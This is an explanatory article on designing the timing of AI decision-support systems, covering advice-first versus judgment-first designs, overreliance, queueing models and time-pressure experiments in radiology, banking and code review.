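# Designing the pace of human-AI interaction in decision-support systems

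## What sets the pace of a decision made with AI

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or an explanation and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists use such systems to look for tumours on scans, doctors to check prescriptions, and lenders to assess loan applications. The pace of the decision consists of when the advice and its explanation appear, how fast they arrive and how long the person has to respond. Somebody has to choose these, but most discussion of decision-support systems is about what the software shows.

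The pace of a decision made with AI depends partly on the setting. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, note that some decisions leave room for a long exchange with the software, while others need an immediate response with very little interaction. Within those limits, the designer can have the software provide information continuously, only when conditions call for it, or in stages so that the person has less to take in at once. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, treats the way advice is presented, including its order, as no less important than its content, and identifies researchers' lack of a common vocabulary for describing presentation as a problem.

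### One scan, from opening to deadline

A radiologist, for example, might read a chest scan with software that marks possible lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancer. Each event in the reading starts an interval, and the designer has some control over each interval.

| Event | Interval that starts here | What the designer can set |
|---|---|---|
| The scan opens | Time alone with the case | Whether marks show at once, after a delay, on request, or only after a first answer |
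| The advice appears | Wait for the explanation | Whether the explanation comes with the marks, later, or on a click |
| The explanation appears | Reading time | Whether the "accept" button works immediately |
| The radiologist deliberates | Thinking time | Whether the system interrupts, reminds her or shows a clock |
| The radiologist answers | Time for second thoughts | Whether she can revise, and how soon the next scan opens |
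| Time runs out | Time past the deadline | Whether the system keeps waiting, passes the scan to a colleague or files a default answer |

Latency is the time between a request to the system and the first sign of its answer. It can account for some of the time a radiologist spends on a case before seeing that answer, but rarely all of it. If the software analysed the scan before she opened it, latency is close to zero, and any remaining wait is the designer's choice.

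Dwell time is how long a recommendation or alert stays on screen before the person accepts or dismisses it. Software can log it easily, but on its own it is a poor measure of how carefully the person considered the recommendation. A mark on a medical image may stay on screen for forty seconds because the reader is studying it or because a phone call interrupted them. An experienced reader may need only two seconds to see that a marked spot is a blood vessel.

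The deadline need not appear on screen at all. A radiologist with no countdown but thirty scans waiting has a deadline all the same.

### Who answers first

The oldest design choice is whether a radiologist commits to an answer before she sees the software's marks. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software that the US Food and Drug Administration first issued in 2012, lists the timing of the software's output among the factors that may affect a clinician's performance. It describes two arrangements. In second reading, the radiologist interprets the scan as usual and sees the output immediately afterwards. In concurrent reading, she can see the output at any time during the interpretation.

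The difference affects how a maker tests the product. In a second-reading study, the radiologist can give both her unaided and aided answers in one sitting. For concurrent reading, she has to read the same scans in separate sessions, and FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that she does not remember the cases.

Outside radiology the same two arrangements go by many names. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first"; other authors write of one-step and two-step decisions, or of AI-before and AI-after. The plainest terms are advice-first, where the person sees the recommendation together with the case, and judgment-first, where the person records a provisional decision, then sees the recommendation and may revise. A distinction from *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* helps to show what changes between them. To predict, in its scheme,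 is to work out an answer from the case, and to decide is to combine the case with whatever help has arrived and settle the matter. In a judgment-first design the person does both. In an advice-first design the AI predicts, and the person may only ever decide. (She may also look away from the marks and form her own view first. Nothing in the design makes her.)

Anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one considers, can happen whether the AI's advice comes before or after the person's own judgment. People who see the advice first may anchor on it, while those who judge first may anchor on their own answer. For example, a radiologist who has just recorded "no nodule" may be slow to take seriously a nodule that the AI has correctly marked.

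### Counting the right scans

Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. A change of pace can reduce one and increase the other, and a single accuracy figure will not show this trade-off. In an invented example, radiologists read 100 scans under each of two designs, giving a yes-or-no answer for each scan, and the AI is right on 80 of them.

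| Correct final answers | AI right (80 scans) | AI wrong (20 scans) | All 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 78 | 4 | 82 |
| Design B | 70 | 12 | 82 |

Both designs score 82%. Under A, though, the radiologists followed 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 80%, and rejected only 2 of the 80 correct ones. Under B, they followed 8 of the wrong recommendations and rejected 10 of the correct ones.

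The tie depends entirely on how often the AI is right. Call that share p. Overall accuracy is then

p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

If a new type of scanner lowers the AI's accuracy to 60%, and the radiologists treat its advice as before, accuracy drops to 66.5% with design A and 76.5% with design B. If the AI improves to 95%, accuracy reaches about 94% with A but only 86% with B. A team that had recorded only each design's overall accuracy of 82% could not have foreseen either result. Sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that readers find) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that they clear) don't show how readers' accuracy differs between scans the AI got right and scans it got wrong, because they group scans only by whether the patient has the disease.

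The split still misclassifies some cases. Suppose the radiologist overlooks a nodule, the software fails to mark it, and she reports a clear scan. The simple count treats this as overreliance, although the advice changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which covers only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree and one of them is correct. It calculates how often people switch when they began wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong.

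To calculate this, a researcher needs to record the person's answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did so and only 4 showed the advice with the case (some did both). The most precise measures of reliance therefore come from sessions in which people answer first, and a team whose product will show its advice at once should be cautious about using those figures.

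### What more time buys

People who answer faster tend to make more mistakes. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces this pattern from insects through rodents to primates and calls it close to inescapable. The standard explanation is "bounded integration", which Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014) review in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*. In this account, a person adds up noisy evidence for each possible answer and responds when the total for one answer reaches a bound. *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making* explains that a high bound makes decisions slow and careful. Decisions made with a low bound are quick but more often wrong, because they rest on too little evidence.

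The simplest mathematical version is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, with random noise of a fixed size (set here to 1), and the person stops once the total has moved a distance a from its starting point in either direction. Then

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2av))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. With v = 1, raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 cuts the error rate from 27% to 12%, and the average time goes from 0.23 units to 0.76. Raising it again to 2 brings errors down to about 2%, at 1.93 units. The second step takes more than twice as much extra time as the first and removes fewer errors.

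When a scan's evidence is a quarter as clear (v = 0.25), the person needs sixteen times as long to keep errors at 12%. A single deadline for all scans therefore affects almost only the hard ones, where the person has to answer with whatever total of evidence she has reached.

These models may not fully apply to a radiologist, because psychologists developed them largely on choices that take a second or two, with evidence arriving steadily. A radiologist searches a scan, and extra minutes help only if she looks somewhere new. The shape of the curve probably carries over better than the numbers. The models also offer a possible, though unproven, link between pace and overreliance. If advice pushes the running total of evidence towards the AI's answer, a hurried person with a low bound may reach it on the advice alone.

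Slowing a decision down to make it more accurate is not always better, because accurate decisions are ineffective if they take too long (Standage, Wang and colleagues, 2015, *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off*). Besides time, the other drawback is workload, meaning how much a task demands of the person doing it.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, the person rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the pace felt), effort, frustration, and how well they think the task went. In the original procedure, the person also picks which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload, and researchers use these choices to weight the average of the six ratings. Many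 researchers skip the weighting and report the plain average.

An average workload score can hide the effects of a change in pace. A compulsory pause might lower temporal demand by 15 points and raise frustration by 15, leaving the unweighted mean unchanged, so the separate scales are worth reporting. But they only measure how the work felt, and a person can find a task easy while repeatedly accepting wrong recommendations.

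### The case for speed and the case for friction

In 2003 David Bates and colleagues published ten "commandments" for clinical decision support, which at the time mostly meant alerts and reminders built from if-then rules. The first was that speed is everything. Bates said in HealthExec's *HCLF*, a trade-press article, that if the system is slow, nothing else about it matters, because "Providers won't pay attention." Under other commandments on the list, which *Theory of radiologist interaction with instant messaging decision support tools* applies to radiology, designers should anticipate needs and deliver in real time, fit the tool into the user's workflow, and ask for additional information only when they really need it. The widely used "five rights" of decision support, as *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* lists them, also include the right time, alongside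 the right information, person, format and channel.

HealthExec reports 40 errors in every 1,000 prescriptions. Suppose a check adds five seconds to each prescription and catches every error. Doctors would then wait about two minutes in total for each error caught, which is a small delay for the benefit. A busy doctor might still be impatient, because 960 of every 1,000 checks would make her wait without finding an error.

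Those who hold the opposing view worry more that people will accept the advice without thinking than that they will ignore it. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, draw on behavioural science to argue that designers have been too quick to treat ease as good. One-click shopping, for example, removes the pause in which a buyer might reconsider, and a waiting period restores it. Chen and Schmidt distinguish four uses of "positive friction": restraining impulses, interrupting autopilot, prompting people to act, and giving up some efficiency to encourage exploration. Interrupting autopilot is closest to the radiologist's case, since her hundredth scan of the week may get less thought than her first. They also warn that the same friction will not suit every situation.

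Natali (2024), in *Frictional AI*, applies this argument to medical diagnosis. She wants professionals to stay engaged and keep their skills, "even at a slight cost in efficiency and comfort", and sorts the possible designs into four protocols. The cautious protocol gives several answers with confidence levels, or no answer. The comparative protocol shows similar past cases and their outcomes. The judicial protocol presents arguments for conflicting conclusions. These three slow the reader by giving her more to interpret. Only the fourth, the adjunct protocol, changes the timing itself, by using the AI as a second opinion. It draws on cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first or to wait.

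La Rosa and Beretta (2025), who advocate friction in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, accept that adjunct designs may be useless or even harmful when time is critical. They also accept that badly designed or excessive friction can frustrate people or lose its effect as they get used to it.

To some extent the two camps are talking about different intervals. Bates objected to systems that deliver slowly, while friction concerns the time a person spends thinking. A designer could satisfy both by having the analysis ready before the scan opens and then choosing when to release it. But a radiologist looking at an empty panel cannot tell a deliberate pause from a slow server unless the screen shows which it is, and she may give up in either case. Requiring her to answer first gives her something to do in the meantime, but it conflicts with the commandment against asking for more than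 the system needs, because the software can mark the nodules without her opinion. Whether her opinion is still worth asking for depends on what she does with the advice afterwards, which experimenters have studied by testing both required first answers and waits.

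## Working out how much time each decision can have

Requiring a first answer or imposing a wait takes time, so before choosing either, a designer has to work out how much time the decision can have. That time is limited because the decision must come early enough to affect the outcome, and because each minute spent on one case delays every case behind it in the queue.

### Working back from the last useful moment

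The time available for a decision is the period in which acting would still help, minus the delay before the case reaches the person and the time needed to carry out the decision. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses the same quantities for reactor operators: the whole time window, the delay before a cue appears, the median time people take to respond, and the time they need to work the controls.

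Suppose a bank can stop a suspicious payment up to 10 minutes after the customer sends it. The software takes 1 minute to flag the payment, and a block takes 2 minutes to go through, which leaves the analyst 7 minutes to decide. If analysts working without AI take a median of 4 minutes, a typical decision fits in that time.

It fits, at least for a typical analyst on a typical payment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for more in its 2007 guidance on what operators must do by hand after a fire. A manual action is feasible if a crew can diagnose the problem and act in the time available. It is reliable only if there is also time to spare for locked doors, stiff valves and crews who react differently to pressure. As an illustration, not a requirement, the NRC cites a reserve suggested in an exercise for an earlier, abandoned rule, which was as long as the crew's time in a demonstration.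 The bank doesn't have time for a reserve that long, because deciding and blocking take 6 minutes, a full reserve would bring the total to 12, and only 9 remain once the flag appears.

A team with enough timing data can estimate how many decisions will be late, and the NRC has funded work on calculating this probability for reactor operators. Decision times usually have a long tail of slow cases, which a lognormal distribution often fits reasonably well. The share of late decisions is then

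1 − Φ(ln(T / M) / σ)

where T is the time available, M is the median time, σ is the spread of the logarithms of the times, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With T = 7, M = 4 and σ = 0.5, about 13% of the bank's decisions would come too late. To get that down to 1%, the analysts would need nearly 13 minutes each.

The 4 minutes in this example is the analysts' time without AI. That is the right figure to use because an analyst who doubts the advice has to work the case out herself, and if she has time only to agree, her approval adds very little. Times with AI tend to be shorter. *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 study in which 102 doctors assessed invented patients with no time limit. The doctors averaged 72.8 seconds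 a case alone and 63.6 seconds with simulated AI advice, written by a general practitioner and checked by cardiologists.

The gap was wider in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where mean reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136 with AI. Without AI, inexperienced readers averaged 228 seconds and very experienced readers 154, so a limit set at the overall average would often cut off the readers who most needed the time.

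When a task takes longer than the time available, the designer can change the task. The NRC suggests storing equipment where the crew will need it, or dividing the work among more people. If those changes are not enough, the plant should rely on something other than an operator, such as fire barriers and automatic suppression. The bank could flag payments sooner, speed up the block or hold payments for longer. A US nuclear industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets requirements for determining whether an operator may take a safety action or an automatic system must, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec.

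The NRC also wants at least one randomly selected crew to show that it can complete a manual action in time before plant staff rely on that action. For a decision-support system, that means timing ordinary reviewers on realistic cases. The time available also has to cover any minimum review time that the law requires.

### Fifteen more seconds

Many decisions have no sharp deadline. A screening mammogram can usually wait until tomorrow, but if radiologists receive more scans each day than they can read, the delay keeps getting longer. Utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that incoming cases take up, gives an early warning of this:

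utilisation = cases per hour × seconds per case ÷ (reviewers × 3,600)

For example, three reviewers might receive 120 cases an hour and spend 75 seconds on each. That is 9,000 seconds of work an hour, and the reviewers have 10,800 seconds available, so utilisation is 0.83. A designer wants to add a 15-second pause before anyone can accept the advice.

| Change | Average seconds per case | Utilisation | Average wait for a reviewer |
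|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 0.83 | 2.1 minutes |
| 15 seconds on one case in five | 78 | 0.87 | 2.8 minutes |
| 9 seconds on every case | 84 | 0.93 | 6.5 minutes |
| 12 seconds on every case | 87 | 0.97 | 14 minutes |
| 15 seconds on every case | 90 | 1.00 | Keeps growing |
| 15 seconds on every case, with a fourth reviewer | 90 | 0.75 | 1.1 minutes |

At a ratio of 1.00, the team has exactly enough time only if reviewers are never idle. But cases arrive irregularly, so a reviewer sometimes has nothing to do, and the team can't use that idle time for cases that arrive later.

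When utilisation is just below 1, backlogs clear slowly. Three reviewers receive 120 cases an hour. At 75 seconds per case, they can handle 144 an hour and clear a backlog of 12 in half an hour. At 87 seconds, they can handle only 124 an hour, and the same backlog takes about three hours to clear, during which more bunches of cases will probably arrive. Healthcare Economist's *queuing analyses in health care* (2020) describes an "elbow" in the curve, after which even a small increase in utilisation dramatically increases delay.

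Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the standard formula for these waits to AI-assisted work:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

Here ρ is utilisation, s is the average seconds per case divided by the number of reviewers, and c is the standard deviation of the time per case divided by its mean. The table assumes that c is 1 and that cases arrive at random. It also treats the three reviewers as one person working three times as fast, which slightly overstates the waits. The first term produces the elbow because it rises from 5 at a utilisation of 0.83 to 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99.

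The c² term means that AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of the time they miss an error that someone has to fix later. Tasks then average 0.85 hours, and their length varies far more. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. These are illustrative model values, not workplace measurements, but they show why "seconds per case" should include the time people later spend on corrections.

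The figure also has to be a mean. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds but a mean of 39 seconds on each examination that the software had tagged as normal. A manager who planned with the median would allow less than half the time needed.

The other examinations took an average of 67 seconds each. The tagged ones made up 57% of the total, but radiologists would save only about 43% of their reading time if they stopped reading them, because the average time per case would rise from 51 seconds to 67. A forecast that reduces the number of cases but leaves the seconds per case unchanged will therefore overestimate the time saved.

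Available time is also easy to overestimate. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a 2026 analysis of Norwegian breast centres, considered replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. This would halve the work of reading screening mammograms, but the paper found only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they have many other duties. If the three reviewers in the example each spent a third of every hour on something else, utilisation would be 1.25 even without an added pause.

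Banks, airlines and police departments routinely use queueing models to plan for demand, but hospitals do so less often, according to Green's *Queueing Theory and Modeling*.

### Work at the machine's pace

Reviewers can average 75 seconds per case whether they or the review tool decide when each case ends. Industrial psychologists studied this kind of control for decades in factories and mail rooms. In machine-paced work, equipment controls when each item arrives and how long the worker has for it, and in self-paced work the worker controls both. Hurrell and Colligan (1987) point out in *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* that there are also mixed forms. A review tool that opens each case automatically and closes it after 90 seconds is fully machine-paced, while one that waits for a click before starting a countdown is mixed.

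Most of the studies that Hurrell and Colligan reviewed found that machine-paced workers produced less, made more errors, or both. The tasks included sorting cards and mail, testing electrical parts and grading timber. Items that take longer seem to cause much of the trouble. In studies from the early 1960s, experienced operators who set their own pace finished most items quickly and a few much more slowly, but they had fewer very long times under machine pacing. Conrad had earlier found that paced workers could match the output of unpaced workers if each item stayed available long enough. When the limit was tighter, workers missed some items because they were not ready and had to wait for others because they were ready too soon.

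If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on easy cases and 200 on hard ones, for an average of 75, a 90-second limit would cut off every hard case.

The evidence on strain is more mixed. Some experiments found higher heart rates under machine pacing, but one using a stapling task did not. In a 1981 interview study at a British car plant, pacing was associated with anxiety but not job dissatisfaction, while repetitive work was associated with dissatisfaction but not anxiety. In Hurrell's 1985 survey of more than two thousand postal workers, those on paced letter-sorting machines reported worse mood on all six measures than those in unpaced jobs. But field studies like these often compared people in different jobs, with little control for pay, age or shifts, and the laboratory studies were short. Hurrell and Colligan nevertheless recommended self-paced work wherever there is a choice.

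Burke and Salvendy made a narrower recommendation in 1981, after analysing 85 studies. As ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011) reports, they advised self-pacing for tasks that demand a lot of thinking or perception, which would include reading scans. Workers may disagree about self-pacing. In a year-long study from 1976, 45% preferred self-paced work, 45% preferred machine-paced work, and 10% did not like work of any type.

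None of these studies involved AI, and their workers mostly handled physical objects. But the problem with slow items probably carries over to AI-assisted decisions, since it depends only on some cases taking much longer than others.

### What reviewers do when cases keep coming

Self-pacing does not remove the pressure of a long queue. Reviewers can keep the queue under control by spending less time on each case, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be a rational response. In their model, a reviewer checks an AI draft only if she thinks its chance of containing an error is above

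θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of the delay that her checking causes to other cases, K is the loss from a missed error, and κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk. A longer queue raises θ. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common, and the threshold goes from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which the reviewer would previously have checked, now goes through unread.

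Records of people reviewing AI-written code are consistent with this, although they don't prove it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code changes that AI agents had proposed in 2025 on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time between a proposal's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because proposals waited longer in queues and not because people spent longer reading them.

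Better AI might explain some of the rise in approvals. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period, which makes a general slide into leniency unlikely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most.

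*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said it had become easier. Forty-two percent reported more pressure to review faster, and 13% reported less. Forty-seven percent reported an increase in reviews that were less thorough than they wanted, and 19% reported a decrease. More than half felt more mentally drained by reviewing than before.

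Using AI for reviews did not solve the problem. Most respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey thought AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because people with heavy workloads were more likely to adopt it. The survey covers one company, and only 9% of the developers invited gave usable answers, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

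Sometimes people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

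Utilisation calculated from current reading times will not reveal it either. Suppose arrivals in the example rise from 120 to 150 an hour and the reviewers cut their reading from 75 seconds to 60. Utilisation stays at 0.83, but at the original 75 seconds it would be 1.04, so the team no longer has time for the reviews it used to do. The calculation should therefore use a reading time from a period when reviewers were not rushing.

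Volume can affect accuracy in radiology as well. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (2024) cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) defines workload as the number, size and complexity of examinations in a given time, so the number of cases is only part of it. Results also vary between hospitals. In the emergency department that *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) describes, radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. Their night reports needed fewer corrections, but the difference could have been due to chance.

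### When nobody answers in time

Even a well-staffed team will miss some deadlines, so the designer has to choose what happens to those cases. Each rule invites different errors.

| When time runs out | Errors to expect |
|---|---|
| The case waits | Decisions that come too late, and hurried ones as the backlog grows |
| A colleague receives it | Hard cases passed along, with nobody clearly responsible |
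| The system drops it | Real problems that nobody acts on |
| The system acts unless someone vetoes | Wrong recommendations that take effect unread |

AI agents are usually designed to wait for a person's response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, which asks the user to confirm before it takes an action with real-world consequences, and an Amazon service that can hand control back to a person who needs to change the details. The drawback is approval fatigue, in which people get used to the prompts and approve without looking. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, which would also lower utilisation. If a case waits past the last moment when a decision would be useful, the result is the same as if the system had dropped it.

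Passing a case to a colleague helps if she is less busy or more expert, but it makes the queue worse if she belongs to the same overloaded team. Suppose one case in ten runs out of time after 75 seconds, and the colleague starts again and takes another 75. The average time spent on each case rises to 82.5 seconds and utilisation rises from 0.83 to 0.92, so more cases run out of time.

The veto rule is level six on the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Both levels could use the same recommendation and screen, and differ only in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a reviewer is too distracted to respond, a good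 recommendation is blocked at level five, while a bad one is carried out at level six.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, accept that high automation may be beneficial where the stakes are low or time is critical. Urgency alone does not settle the matter, though, because a wrong action may do more harm than none. If the AI is right with probability p, and doing nothing is harmless when it is wrong, acting by default is the better choice when

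p × (cost of failing to act) > (1 − p) × (cost of acting wrongly)

If p is 0.9, acting is better than dropping the case as long as a wrong action is less than nine times as harmful as a missed one. But p has to be the AI's accuracy on the cases that run out of time, which may well be the hard ones. If p is only 0.6 on those cases, the limit falls to one and a half times.

The designer also has to decide when the veto window opens. In the example with three reviewers and a utilisation of 0.83, about half of all cases wait more than a minute before a reviewer is free to look at them. If a 60-second window opened when each case joined the queue, the system would act on many recommendations that no reviewer had seen, and its log entries for them would look the same as those for cases a reviewer had read and agreed with. Starting the window when a reviewer opens the case avoids this, provided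 that the wait in the queue leaves enough time for the full window before the last useful moment.

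## How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

People under time pressure answer sooner, and they may also rely on the AI more than usual or pay it less attention, even long before any deadline. Which happens seems to depend largely on whether they already had their own answer when the advice appeared.

### Sick aliens and two timers

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023; appeared at a conference in March 2024) asked online workers to act as doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of rules linking combinations of symptoms to medicines. Some rules led to another symptom instead of a medicine, so people often had to chain two rules. Two medicines were correct for each alien. The better one, which accounted for more of the alien's symptoms, scored 1, the other scored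 0.5, and anything else scored 0.

The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It gave one of the intermediate symptoms as its explanation. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when it did not recommend the best medicine.

The screen showed two timers to create time pressure. One counted down the whole session. The other gave 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. In the judgment-first design, this second timer reset to 20 seconds after the first answer. People could keep working on an alien after the time ran out, so the results show the effect of feeling hurried rather than of an enforced time limit.

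In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Some got no AI advice, some saw the advice before making their own judgment, some saw it after, and a "mixed" group got one of these three setups at random for each puzzle.

| Design | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
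| Advice-first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Judgment-first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| Mixed | No | 0.73 | 76 | 0.50 |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice-first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Judgment-first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |
| Mixed | Yes | 0.73 | 54 | 0.44 |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, the advice-first group was significantly faster than the other two (p = 0.02) and overrelied on the AI significantly more (p = 0.04). Its overreliance also rose significantly, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). Accuracy still did not differ significantly between the AI groups. Timers seem to have reduced accuracy most for people without AI, from 0.66 to 0.51, although Swaroop and colleagues give no significance test for this drop.

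The large increase in overreliance had little effect on accuracy. The AI recommended something other than the best medicine on only 40% of puzzles, so a gap of 15 percentage points in overreliance affects 6 puzzles in 100. Copying the weaker medicine also earned half marks. If people copied weaker and wrong medicines equally often, those 6 puzzles would lower the average score by at most 0.045, which could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. The harm would be greater in a job where second-best answers earn nothing.

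The advice-first group also worked faster. At 41 seconds per puzzle, an advice-first user finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and follows poor advice about 7 times. At 55 seconds per puzzle, a judgment-first user finishes about 22 and follows poor advice about 4 times. Swaroop and colleagues consider advice-first the better trade-off under time pressure. That is reasonable if leaving an alien untreated is about as bad as giving it the wrong treatment, but in many real decisions, failing to act and acting wrongly are not equally harmful.

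The drift-diffusion model can put numbers on the suggested link between hurry and overreliance. If wrong advice gives the AI's answer a head start h, and v and a are as before, the chance of ending with the wrong answer is

(e^(2vh) − e^(−2av)) / (e^(2av) − e^(−2av))

With v = 1 and h = 0.3, a person with a bound of 1 errs in 23% of cases when the advice is wrong. If hurry lowers her bound to 0.5, she errs in 62%. When the advice is right, the head start favours the right answer (h = −0.3), and the same drop in her bound raises her errors only from 6% to 8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to the alien puzzles, which had several possible answers. But the pattern is similar in that hurry adds few errors when the AI is right and many when it is wrong.

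### Hurried habits and heavy reliers

In the other experiment, the same 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice-first rose only from 51% without a timer to 56% with one, which was not significant (p = 0.13), apparently because people kept hurrying after the timer was removed. Those who started without a timer were significantly faster in their next untimed block, after a timed one, than in their first, and behaved much as they had under pressure.

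Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and keep doing so, even if it makes them somewhat less accurate. Practice could explain part of the change, since most people get faster at puzzles anyway. Still, if hurried habits persist, staff who learn a review tool during a rush may keep hurrying through it in quiet weeks. A trial that switches the same people between a hurried and an unhurried version could also underestimate the difference between the two versions, as this one probably did.

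People were fairly consistent in how much they overrelied on the AI. In the 316-person experiment, whether someone was in the more reliant half during the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, with or without timers. In the smaller experiment, behaviour in the first block predicted later overreliance only if that block was timed. None of the personality traits measured by questionnaire significantly predicted overreliance.

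The less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it. The more reliant half did not beat both. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because people who copy bad advice will score lower. But the pattern was much the same when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

The researchers then compared how the two halves of the timed mixed group, heavy and lighter reliers, handled easy and hard puzzles. Hard puzzles looked the same as easy ones but required checking many more alternatives to find the best medicine. On hard puzzles, heavy reliers scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, their accuracy was about the same either way, and they were faster when the advice came first. Answering first on hard puzzles slowed lighter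 reliers down and improved their accuracy only a little.

A designer could use this by requiring a first answer only on hard cases, and only from people who rely heavily on the AI. But the analysis was exploratory, and the paper reports no significance test for the rise from 55% to 70%. Given the group sizes, the rise probably depends on about twenty people.

Mixing designs can also increase overreliance. Without timers, people overrelied more on the AI's advice in advice-first puzzles when these came up only occasionally than when every puzzle was advice-first (p = 0.001). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They found no sign of it under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

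### Less time to answer, or less time to reconsider

In a judgment-first decision, a designer can shorten the time before the first answer and the time to revise it. The timers in the alien study shortened both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied them separately while people solved spatial problems and estimated counts. Shortening the time before the first answer affected the two tasks differently. The time for revision had a clearer effect. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it, and tended to keep their own answer when they had less time.

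Hurry increased reliance in the alien task but seemed to have the opposite effect here, and the order of the answers may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues always asked for the person's answer first. To change it, the person has to compare two answers and find a reason to think their own is worse, while keeping it takes no effort. In an advice-first design, accepting the AI's answer is what takes no effort. Hurry can therefore strengthen anchoring in both designs, to the person's own answer when it comes first and to the AI's when the advice comes first.

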